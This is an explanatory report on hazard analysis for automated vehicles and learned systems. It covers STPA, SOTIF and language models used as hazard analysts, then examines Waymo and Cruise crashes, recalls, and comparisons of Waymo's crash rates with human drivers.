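HARA's guide words describe departures from a specified function, so they suit a brake better than a learned pedestrian detector. The depot's requirements include detecting all pedestrians "all the time", which no learned detector achieves. If the detector misses a crouching worker, a fault monitor would not register a loss of function.

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the carmaker BYD, describes four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and find out what could cause them. Pandey and colleagues did not carry out an STPA, but their requirements are detailed enough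 to sketch one.

The loss is the death or injury of a worker. The hazard is a van moving towards a person and already too close to stop. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that a van must always be able to stop before it reaches anyone.

The control structure shows who or what gives each command, and what feedback they get. The operator can order the central computer to stop a van. The computer sends paths and stop commands to the van's control unit, which commands the brakes, steering and throttle. The depot's sensors send information back, and the van reports its position and speed. Workers belong in the diagram too, because they can press the emergency buttons.

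The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the control unit's command to brake, the results might look like this:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example in the depot |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The van does not brake for a worker its sensors have failed to recognise |
| The command itself creates danger | The van brakes hard for a plastic bag, and a human-driven vehicle behind it swerves towards a worker |
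| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The van loses contact with the computer and waits three seconds before braking |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | After a power cut, the computer resumes from an old picture of the depot, and the van sets off towards a worker who has moved |

The three-second wait required in the depot study is dangerous even if nothing breaks. A van at 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second) travels about 20 metres in three seconds, but its own sensors reach only 10 metres. Pandey and colleagues chose the wait because of that sensor range, and they mistakenly state that the van travels 10 metres in that time.

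Suppose that a worker steps into a van's path. The central computer detects the worker and sends the van a new path, but the message arrives two and a half seconds late. By then the van has covered almost 17 metres on its old path. The requirement allows delays of up to three seconds, so the link has not failed. The van's own sensors also work, but they detect only what is within 10 metres ahead. According to the study's figures, a van at this speed needs more than that to stop, so it would brake but still hit the worker.

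A list of component failures would miss this danger because no component has failed. HARA nearly identified it, since late path updates are among the eight hazards. But the three-second rule was supposed to be the remedy, and an analyst who sees a remedy next to a fault may not look further. STPA treats the remedy as a command like any other, so the analyst has to consider whether it could come too late. This leads to the constraint that the van must begin braking while it still has room to stop. At top speed the van covers its 10-metre sensor range in 1.5 seconds, so it has well under that time to begin braking.

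The emergency buttons have a similar weakness. Each one stops only the vehicles within 10 metres, and a van travelling at top speed from 15 metres away could reach the button in just over two seconds.

STPA produces long lists. Becker and colleagues used both STPA and guide words on nine automated functions for a city bus. For automatic parking in a bus yard, the function most like the depot, guide words gave 35 malfunctions, while STPA gave 85 unsafe control actions and 122 causal scenarios. Many entries lead to the same hazard, so STPA didn't necessarily find more than twice as many dangers. The results for all nine functions reduced to 18 hazards.

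Zhong and colleagues deal with the length by rating unsafe control actions for severity, exposure and controllability, as in HARA, so that engineers can investigate the causes of the worst ones. In their comparison, a traditional review of how each component can fail is still better than STPA at assessing component reliability.

### Dangerous without a fault

The car industry has a separate standard for dangers that arise without a fault, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448. It covers functional insufficiencies, where either the specification is inadequate, as with the three-second rule, or the system does not perform well enough, as with a detector that misses crouching workers. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not faults, cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

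ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. Some invented examples from the depot:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A worker in a bright vest crosses in good light, and tests show that the van stops | Low sun dazzles the cameras at the east gate, and tests show late detection |
| Unknown | An odd situation that nobody has considered, but which the van would handle | A worker pushes a mirrored cabinet that the sensors mistake for empty floor, and nobody has tried it |

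Ansys' *What is SOTIF?* explains that the most urgent work is to discover unknown unsafe scenarios so that engineers can deal with them. They might improve the sensors, restrict the function (for instance, by closing the east gate at sunrise), or hand control to a person. Engineers can never show that they have found every unsafe scenario, so the SOTIF standard includes a separate evaluation of the remaining risk from unknown scenarios. Somebody has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

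ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals with the AI components themselves. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a faster and less settled format than a full standard. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and includes guidance on deriving safety requirements, choosing an architecture and managing data. In the depot, engineers could replace the requirement "detect all pedestrians all the time" with a maximum miss rate at a given distance, then check that the training and test images include enough crouching workers.

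ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It also gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, so it offers little help to an engineer who wants a language model to write the hazard analysis. The document may soon change, because ISO marked it as due for revision (status code 90.92) in February 2026.

### STPA on systems that learn

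STPA comes from industries such as aviation, and researchers have begun to test whether it works for machine learning. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on three systems: a Dutch model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns to adjust insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They consulted developers and other experts, drew nine control diagrams, and wrote a guideline based on this work, called PHASE, for people without safety training.

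The steps of STPA needed only a few adaptations. Some unsafe control actions were malfunctions, such as a pump that delivers too little insulin, but others were poor decisions by designers or users, or failures of communication between teams. For example, the sepsis model is supposed to raise the alarm before doctors suspect an infection, but the people preparing its training data could choose variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. The model would then look accurate in testing but warn too late to be of use, and an engineer who checked the finished system for faults would find none.

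PHASE shows that analysts can use STPA on such systems. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether they find more hazards than they would with another method. The analysts also had difficulty with the learned part, because developers choose the data and the architecture but do not control what the model learns from them and may not understand it. An STPA diagram can show everything around the model in detail but the model itself only as a single box.

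In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published outline of a safety argument for the most advanced AI models and found technical, human and organisational causes of failure that the outline had not made explicit. The outline was not meant to be exhaustive, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with a finished analysis would be.

### Language models as hazard analysts

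A thorough STPA takes experts a long time, but language models can quickly produce lists of possible losses and hazards. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyse a simple app that recommends hiking trails. The model helped them identify 145 possible losses for 20 groups of people, and then 1,159 hazards, in a few minutes and for less than two dollars. With human supervision, they merged the hazards into 50.

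One of the 50 hazards was that the app might recommend a trail during dangerous conditions, which could kill a hiker. Hong and colleagues chose three others to develop further: poor personalisation, missing performance monitoring and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. The choice is understandable because they aimed to demonstrate the method on an everyday app, but it shows that someone still has to decide which hazards on a long list matter. The researchers warn against relying on the model to decide this, and they did not compare its list with one by safety experts.

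Wu and colleagues compared nine language models with experts on 3,000 cases from industrial HARA workshops, all about a vehicle that moves forward when it should not. The models were good at naming the people at risk but much worse at reproducing the experts' account of how the accident would happen, where no model scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. These low scores may partly understate the models' ability, because in one example the experts' answer mentions a downhill road that is missing from the scenario as printed in the paper.

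The ratings were worse still. Wu and colleagues measured them with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare grades as much weight as common ones. The best result for the ASIL was 0.261, by GPT-5.5. A few simple rules scored 0.171, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning increased the most dangerous kind of error, dismissing a case with a real ASIL as QM, from 14.9% to 41% of such cases.

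Two human reviewers agreed with each other about 90% of the time. That number is not directly comparable with a macro-F1 score, and the reviewers were checking existing ratings, which is easier than rating from scratch. But the models' best plain accuracy was only 53.3%, on data that overrepresents the lenient QM grade. AI companies have released stronger models since, so the gap may have narrowed.

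Giving the model a narrower task seems to help. SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a tool that first produces a system description for engineers to review, and only then suggests hazards. In one small manufacturing case, the tool gave better results than an ordinary chatbot and took less expert time than workshops. Experts working without it still produced a more complete list of hazards.

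The tools can also introduce errors. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, warn that such tools may cite safety standards that do not exist, or write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their own tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action. The language model must fill each slot or justify leaving it empty, so it cannot skip one without giving a reason. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

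### Completeness, judgement and change

No hazard analysis can prove that it is complete. Tetteh and colleagues' tool has slots for every command in the control structure, but a language model also draws up that structure, and a controller it leaves out gets no slots. Human analysts also leave things out. The depot contains human-driven service vehicles, yet none of the study's eight hazards involves a collision with one. Becker and colleagues used seven guide words instead of four. One of them, "incorrect direction", would have prompted the depot's analysts to consider a van that reverses when it should go forward.

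Mylius replies that a systematic method at least makes the coverage easier to check. A reviewer can see which commands the analysts considered, but can't tell from a brainstormed list what they overlooked. This is a good argument for STPA over brainstorming, though the reviewer still has to notice if part of the system is missing from the diagram.

Ratings depend on judgement. In fast, open traffic, the depot study gives the van's own obstacle detection and brakes only a B, because automatic emergency braking makes the situation more controllable. But emergency braking needs a signal from the obstacle detector and works through the brakes, so it cannot help if either has failed. If it were not counted, both goals might well deserve a C. Readers cannot tell whether they do, because the study publishes the grades without the separate ratings behind them.

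An analyst can also lower a grade by describing the situation in too much detail. Workers walk near vans every day, but they rarely crouch behind a pallet at dusk on a wet floor, so the exposure rating falls and the ASIL may fall with it. Becker and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 requires situations to be defined broadly for this reason. They also found a gap in its guidance. Crossing railway tracks is uncommon for vehicles in general, but a bus whose route crosses them does so on every trip.

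Mylius defends qualitative judgement for advanced AI because there is little data and the possible consequences are severe, so precise probabilities might be misleading. This argument is weaker for a depot, where the cameras could record how often people walk in front of vans.

Another common objection is that hazard analysis costs too much. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial was about the reliability of online services, but it suggests that a small team can get useful results without analysing everything.

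Updates are a harder problem for systems that learn. If the depot's developers retrain the pedestrian detector, the documented functions and commands stay the same, but the detector may miss people it used to recognise. Rismani and colleagues recommend repeating STPA throughout a system's life, and say the diagram has a place to record changes in what a model has learned. Mylius says the diagram also shows which commands a change affects, so updating it takes less work than revising a long text.

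These replies are convincing for changes that people can describe, such as raising the speed limit from 10 to 15 miles per hour. But nobody can say in advance what retraining will change inside the detector, so the engineers have to repeat the tests for every scenario that depends on it, including the ones the old version passed.

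## What keeps a driverless car from killing people?

A driverless car relies on several layers of safeguards, because engineers cannot foresee every dangerous situation and nobody in the car will take over when one arises. The example of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van shows how these layers work.

Something very similar happened in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school and hurried across the street between two stopped vehicles. An empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, was approaching at 17 miles per hour. It braked but hit her. She fell, then walked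 to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

### Before the pedestrian appears

The operational design domain determines whether the car may drive on that street. A company can exclude freeways, heavy fog, or the roads around a school when the school day starts. Waymo's domain included that street, and the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger outside the school.

The next layer is the sensors. Many driverless cars combine cameras, radar and laser scanners whose fields of view overlap, so that one can pick up what another misses. Cameras are good at recognising a child but suffer from glare, while radar works in fog but gives a coarse picture. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, calls for at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. Its target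 is one fatality in a billion hours of driving, which nobody can test directly. But if two subsystems each fail once in about 32,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check the failure rate of each subsystem against recorded driving.

The calculation depends on the sensors failing independently, but a parked van can hide a child from the cameras and the laser scanners at the same time. Extra sensors help in that case only if they are mounted where they can see around or under the van.

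Prediction software estimates where everyone nearby will be over the next few seconds. It can be wrong even if the sensors have detected everything correctly. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* that its software could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles. It updated the software in March 2023. A parked van can hide a person from the sensors, so the software has to allow for someone it hasn't detected, using clues such as a school, the time of day and a row of stopped cars.

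The main way the software can allow for a hidden child is to slow the car down. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14. A car moving at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14, so the fast response may well have spared her a serious injury.

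But a slightly slower car would probably not have hit her. Over a given distance, steady braking reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 miles per hour to 6 reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, and stopping from 15 requires a reduction of only 15² = 225. A car going 15 miles per hour would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if she had appeared at the same distance and the car had responded and braked in the same way. The car that hit her had left a 15-mile-per-hour school zone only about 40 feet earlier.

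Five days after the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the nearby school and the children around it, and whether it had kept to the speed limits (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo's comparison with a human driver does not show that the car was cautious enough if the modelled human was also driving at 17 miles per hour, because a careful driver might have been going slower.

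### A safe distance that can be proved

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a definition of careful driving that engineers could prove a car follows. They argue that test mileage cannot provide this assurance. By their figures, human drivers have a fatal accident about once every million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the testing would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

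Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where your view is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The simplest formula gives the minimum safe distance *d* behind another car in the same lane:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

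- *v* is the speed of the following car, in this case the driverless one.
- *u* is the speed of the leading car.
- *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the response time, the delay before the following car starts to brake.
- *a* is the most the following car might accelerate during that delay.
- *b* is the minimum braking that the following car will then apply.
- *B* is the hardest braking to expect from the leading car.

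If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The first two terms are the distance the driverless car covers before it brakes, in the worst case, where it is still accelerating. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the leading car covers while it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 3 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The driverless car covers 7.5 + 0.375 metres before it brakes and reaches 16.5 metres per second. It then needs 16.5² ÷ 8 = 34.0 metres to stop. The leading car needs 15² ÷ 16 = 14.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore 7.5 + 0.375 + 34.0 − 14.1, or about 27.8 metres.

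Most of that distance comes from assuming that the driverless car brakes only half as hard as the car in front. If it were also certain to brake at 8 m/s², 10.8 metres would be enough.

When the gap becomes too short, RSS requires a "proper response". The car may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds this way will never hit the car in front from behind. The proof works because the response begins as soon as the gap becomes unsafe, when there is still just enough room to stop. They also prove that there would be no collisions if all road users followed the full set of rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for cars travelling in the same direction or towards each other.

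These proofs rest on assumptions about the world:

- The car's perception is correct. If the sensors place the leading car ten metres too far away, the car will follow the rule and may still crash.
- The driverless car can respond within *ρ* and brake by at least *b*, including on ice or wet leaves.
- The leading car does not reverse or slow down more sharply than *B*. A car that runs into a stationary lorry slows down much more sharply than any brakes could manage.

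Engineers could make the last assumption safer by choosing a higher *B*. If they assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, the safe distance in the example would rise from 27.8 to 41.9 metres, and other drivers would keep pulling into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what drivers may expect of one another.

RSS offers less protection to the pedestrian behind the van. Once she is visible, the car has to brake. Before that, RSS lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump into its path, because otherwise it would have to crawl past every parked vehicle. If she does and the car cannot stop in time, it may have followed every rule, and under RSS it is not responsible for her death. RSS guarantees that a car will not cause certain accidents, but not that it will never kill anyone. Regulators could narrow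 that gap by requiring cars to expect faster, less careful pedestrians near schools.

### Checks outside the learned driver

RSS applies to a car's actions, not to how its software chose them, so engineers can use it to check a neural network they do not fully understand. The network proposes a path. A separate program calculates the car's maximum acceleration or minimum braking for each nearby road user and applies the strictest limit. If the path breaks that limit, the program overrides it and brakes. Calculating these limits separately for each road user keeps the program simple enough for engineers to verify.

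A checker of this kind catches bad decisions but not perception errors. If it gets its list of objects from the same perception software the network uses, and that software has missed a pedestrian, the checker will approve a path that hits the pedestrian. An independent collision-avoidance system needs its own sensor and computer and a direct connection to the brakes. It can have the very narrow task of braking when something solid is ahead and the car is about to run out of room to stop.

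Such a system must not brake too readily either. Cruise warned in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* that unexpected braking by its cars could increase the risk of a rear-end collision with a closely following vehicle. Designers therefore tend to set the independent system to act late, when braking can reduce the speed of an impact but may not prevent it.

End-to-end learned driving makes these checks harder to build. In the older design, one module detects objects, another predicts their movements and a third plans a path, so a checker can compare the list of objects with the plan. In an end-to-end design, a single network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, and it may never produce such a list. Developers can train the network to produce one as well, but the list may omit the same objects that the network misses when driving, and nothing ensures that the network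 uses the list to drive. A second perception system used only by the checker is more reliable, but it costs money and needs more computing power.

The safety argument for end-to-end driving is that a single network might learn to slow down for a pair of feet visible under a van, whereas the parts of a modular system pass on only the information its designers thought to include. That makes the learned driver better on average, but it still needs an outside check because nobody can predict where it will fail to notice the feet.

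### Brakes, safe stops and remote help

Once the car has detected the pedestrian, it has to stop. It has no driver to press harder on the brake pedal if the electronics fail, so it needs a second way to brake and steer, with its own power supply and a computer that can take over within a fraction of a second. At 17 miles per hour, the car moves another 76 centimetres towards her for every tenth of a second without brakes.

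After a failure or a crash, the car must also reach a minimal risk condition without human help, usually by stopping. But stopping in a fast lane risks a rear-end collision, and stopping across a junction can block an ambulance. Pulling over avoids both, but it requires the car to move, so the software must first confirm that nobody is in front of the car or underneath it.

Remote assistance is meant to help with such decisions. The NTSB describes it as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a vehicle in driverless operation. The assistant does not drive the car and could not save the pedestrian in the second before an impact. But afterwards the assistant can watch the video and see that someone is hurt. In Santa Monica, the Waymo stopped and stayed in its lane. An assistant in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

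After questioning the industry, US Senator Markey (2026) found that companies differ in where they locate their remote assistants, what qualifications they require and how much connection delay they accept. He asked NHTSA to investigate.

### The Cruise crash

A manoeuvre meant to reach a minimal risk condition badly injured a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the robotaxi moved to the right and braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet under the car.

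Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash, identified other errors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car reached 7.7 miles per hour while dragging her. The car was already in the lane beside the kerb, but the software did not register this because it had misjudged the car's location. One camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software detected them briefly, but never classified them as a person or tracked them. These errors amount to a functional insufficiency, since the camera was working and recorded what a human would have needed to see.

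Opinions differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car had correctly tracked both the woman and the other vehicle, and hit her because the other driver launched her into its path. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid the impact, but that its software could not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit. These accounts are compatible, since the software tracked the woman and the other vehicle accurately but did not anticipate their collision. A cautious human driver might have slowed down on seeing a person in front of the neighbouring car.

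The dragging was much easier to prevent. The same paper suggests that a robotaxi should wait for a remote human's confirmation before it moves after hitting a pedestrian. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while its own crisis team worked it out early the next morning. Cruise had people who could recognise the danger, but the car could move without their confirmation.

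Cruise paused driverless operation and recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It reported that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company could easily test its cars for several million miles without encountering such a defect.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although NHTSA had received the video. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for these omissions. It then admitted to a criminal charge of filing a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors put the case on hold for three years, on condition that Cruise keep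 to the agreement.

NHTSA (2025) closed its safety investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. It had reviewed 1,113 conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision and three in an injury. In all five collisions, the car had tried to avoid the person. NHTSA had opened the investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, but closed it without saying whether they were.

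### Waymo and the school buses

American traffic laws generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around such a bus while students were getting off. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

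Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of its cars correctly stopped for school buses but then drove on. The cars have a feature that stops them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. It had not caused this problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, a stopped car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the school bus and moved to get out of the way. The old feature and the new prediction method together produced an unsafe command, and STPA is designed to find such interactions.

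Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that getting out of the way no longer took precedence over staying stopped, and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It noted that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That is a second layer of protection, but a child who runs out from in front of a bus is hidden until the last moment, like the pedestrian behind the van.

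The update did not end the problem. The NTSB is investigating Waymos that passed school buses in Austin, Texas, on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the update. A letter listing 19 incidents had asked Waymo to stop driving during certain hours, and Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so. Keeping the cars away at those hours would have protected the children whether or not the engineers understood the fault.

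Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. The query, which began on 6 November 2026, examines whether the remedy was adequate. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix was in place. The query is not a finding that the recall failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. The lack of citations is weak evidence, because the first incident that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to one.

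### Emergency scenes and closed lanes

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless systems about how their cars behave around police, firefighters and ambulances. He described a "clear pattern" of interference, in which driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). A car that stops in front of an ambulance may have reached what its software treats as a minimal risk condition, but it still delays treatment for a patient elsewhere.

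Morrison called the inability to handle such scenes a functional insufficiency and rejected the idea that these scenes are rare "edge cases". Developers cannot rely on remote assistance if an assistant takes a minute to answer and the ambulance needs the road immediately.

In the letter, NHTSA told developers to prioritise the problem and announced meetings with them by the end of July. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* points out that the letter specified no penalties. In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA said it had begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017.

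Part of the problem remained in November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two recalls of all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals and the other because they had entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo had no final remedy for this problem when it filed the recall, so it is keeping its cars off freeways for now.

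## What does the crash record of driverless cars show?

Recalls reveal faults but don't show how often driverless cars hurt people, so researchers compare the cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers. So far, Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets. The cars have not driven enough miles for researchers to tell whether they also kill fewer people. Nearly all of this evidence concerns Waymo, because other American operators publish little or nothing about their mileage.

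### Three serious crashes instead of 58

By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes these rates per million miles, counting every crash regardless of fault:

| Worst outcome in the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
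| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82%. The expected number is therefore 55 ÷ 0.9482, or about 58, and the cars had 58 − 55 = 3. (Multiplying the rates in the table by 271.3 gives 57 and 2.7, because Waymo rounds them.)

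Three is a small number, so luck could have played a part. But if the fleet's long-run average over this distance were 8.8 such crashes, which is still 85% below 58, it would have three or fewer only about one time in 40.

San Francisco accounts for about 32 of the expected crashes, more than half, because its human benchmark is 0.39 per million miles, almost four times the figure for Phoenix. In the other four areas together, human drivers would have had about 25 serious crashes, and Waymo had one.

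The advantage varies with the type of crash. At junctions, where a car can avoid running a red light, Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with an injury and human drivers would have had 404. The gap is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where a car can do little about a driver behind it who fails to stop. Waymo's cars had 88 of these with an injury and human drivers would have had 169. Those 88 make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

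### Making the two counts comparable

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that it must file by law. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects, so the order originally covered property damage of any amount, and many of the reported crashes are trivial. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour in 41% of Waymo's reported crashes.

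Since an amendment took effect on 16 June 2025, companies have had to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage, involved a single vehicle, or involved the automated car hitting something. Waymo (2025) points out in its release notes that a gentle bump between a Waymo and another car is now reported only if the Waymo hit the other car. The company has therefore stopped comparing crashes that only damaged property. Companies must still report crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

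For human drivers, Waymo uses police records and official traffic estimates, but NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. If the police record only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, their count must be multiplied by 100 ÷ 68, or about 1.47, to correct it. Without this correction, the human injury rate in the table would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

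Waymo makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries, which if anything makes its record look worse. But it counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, and classes it as "unknown" until then, so the three serious crashes could later become four or five.

The location adjustment is needed because people drive all over a county, while robotaxis spend more of their time in dense districts where crashes are common. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. Their average is 3. If a robotaxi fleet drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 5, because that is how often human drivers would crash on the same mix of streets. Waymo does this calculation with a fine grid of map cells.

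Robotaxis also work late, when more drivers are drunk or tired. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's first 127 million miles with human driving matched by place, hour and day of the week. Human drivers on the same streets and schedule would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (95% confidence interval 78% to 100%).

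Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. In 2022 American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a robotaxi that crashed as often as a human driver look over 70% more dangerous.

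### The insurance institute's recount

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing the driverless crashes that an ordinary motorist would never have reported, rather than adjusting the police figures for human drivers.

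The researchers began with 1,692 reports filed under NHTSA's order between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed many duplicates, as well as incidents that happened on private property, with a human driving, or without a real crash, such as a car being struck by the arm of a parking gate. That left 736 crashes. They read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's exposed sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%) and counted both. Sixty-four of these involved a Waymo with no human driver.

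| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

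The Austin result means very little. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance and Waymo had two. One crash fewer would have put Waymo 48% lower. (The study's text says 3% higher, but the raw counts give 4%, the figure in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).)

Waymo reports one of its largest advantages in San Francisco. The institute used human crashes from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while the robotaxis at that time drove roughly within the city itself. The institute's rate for human drivers is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's adjusted benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco by the institute's method and has 90% fewer by its own. Waymo does better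 than human drivers by both methods, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with.

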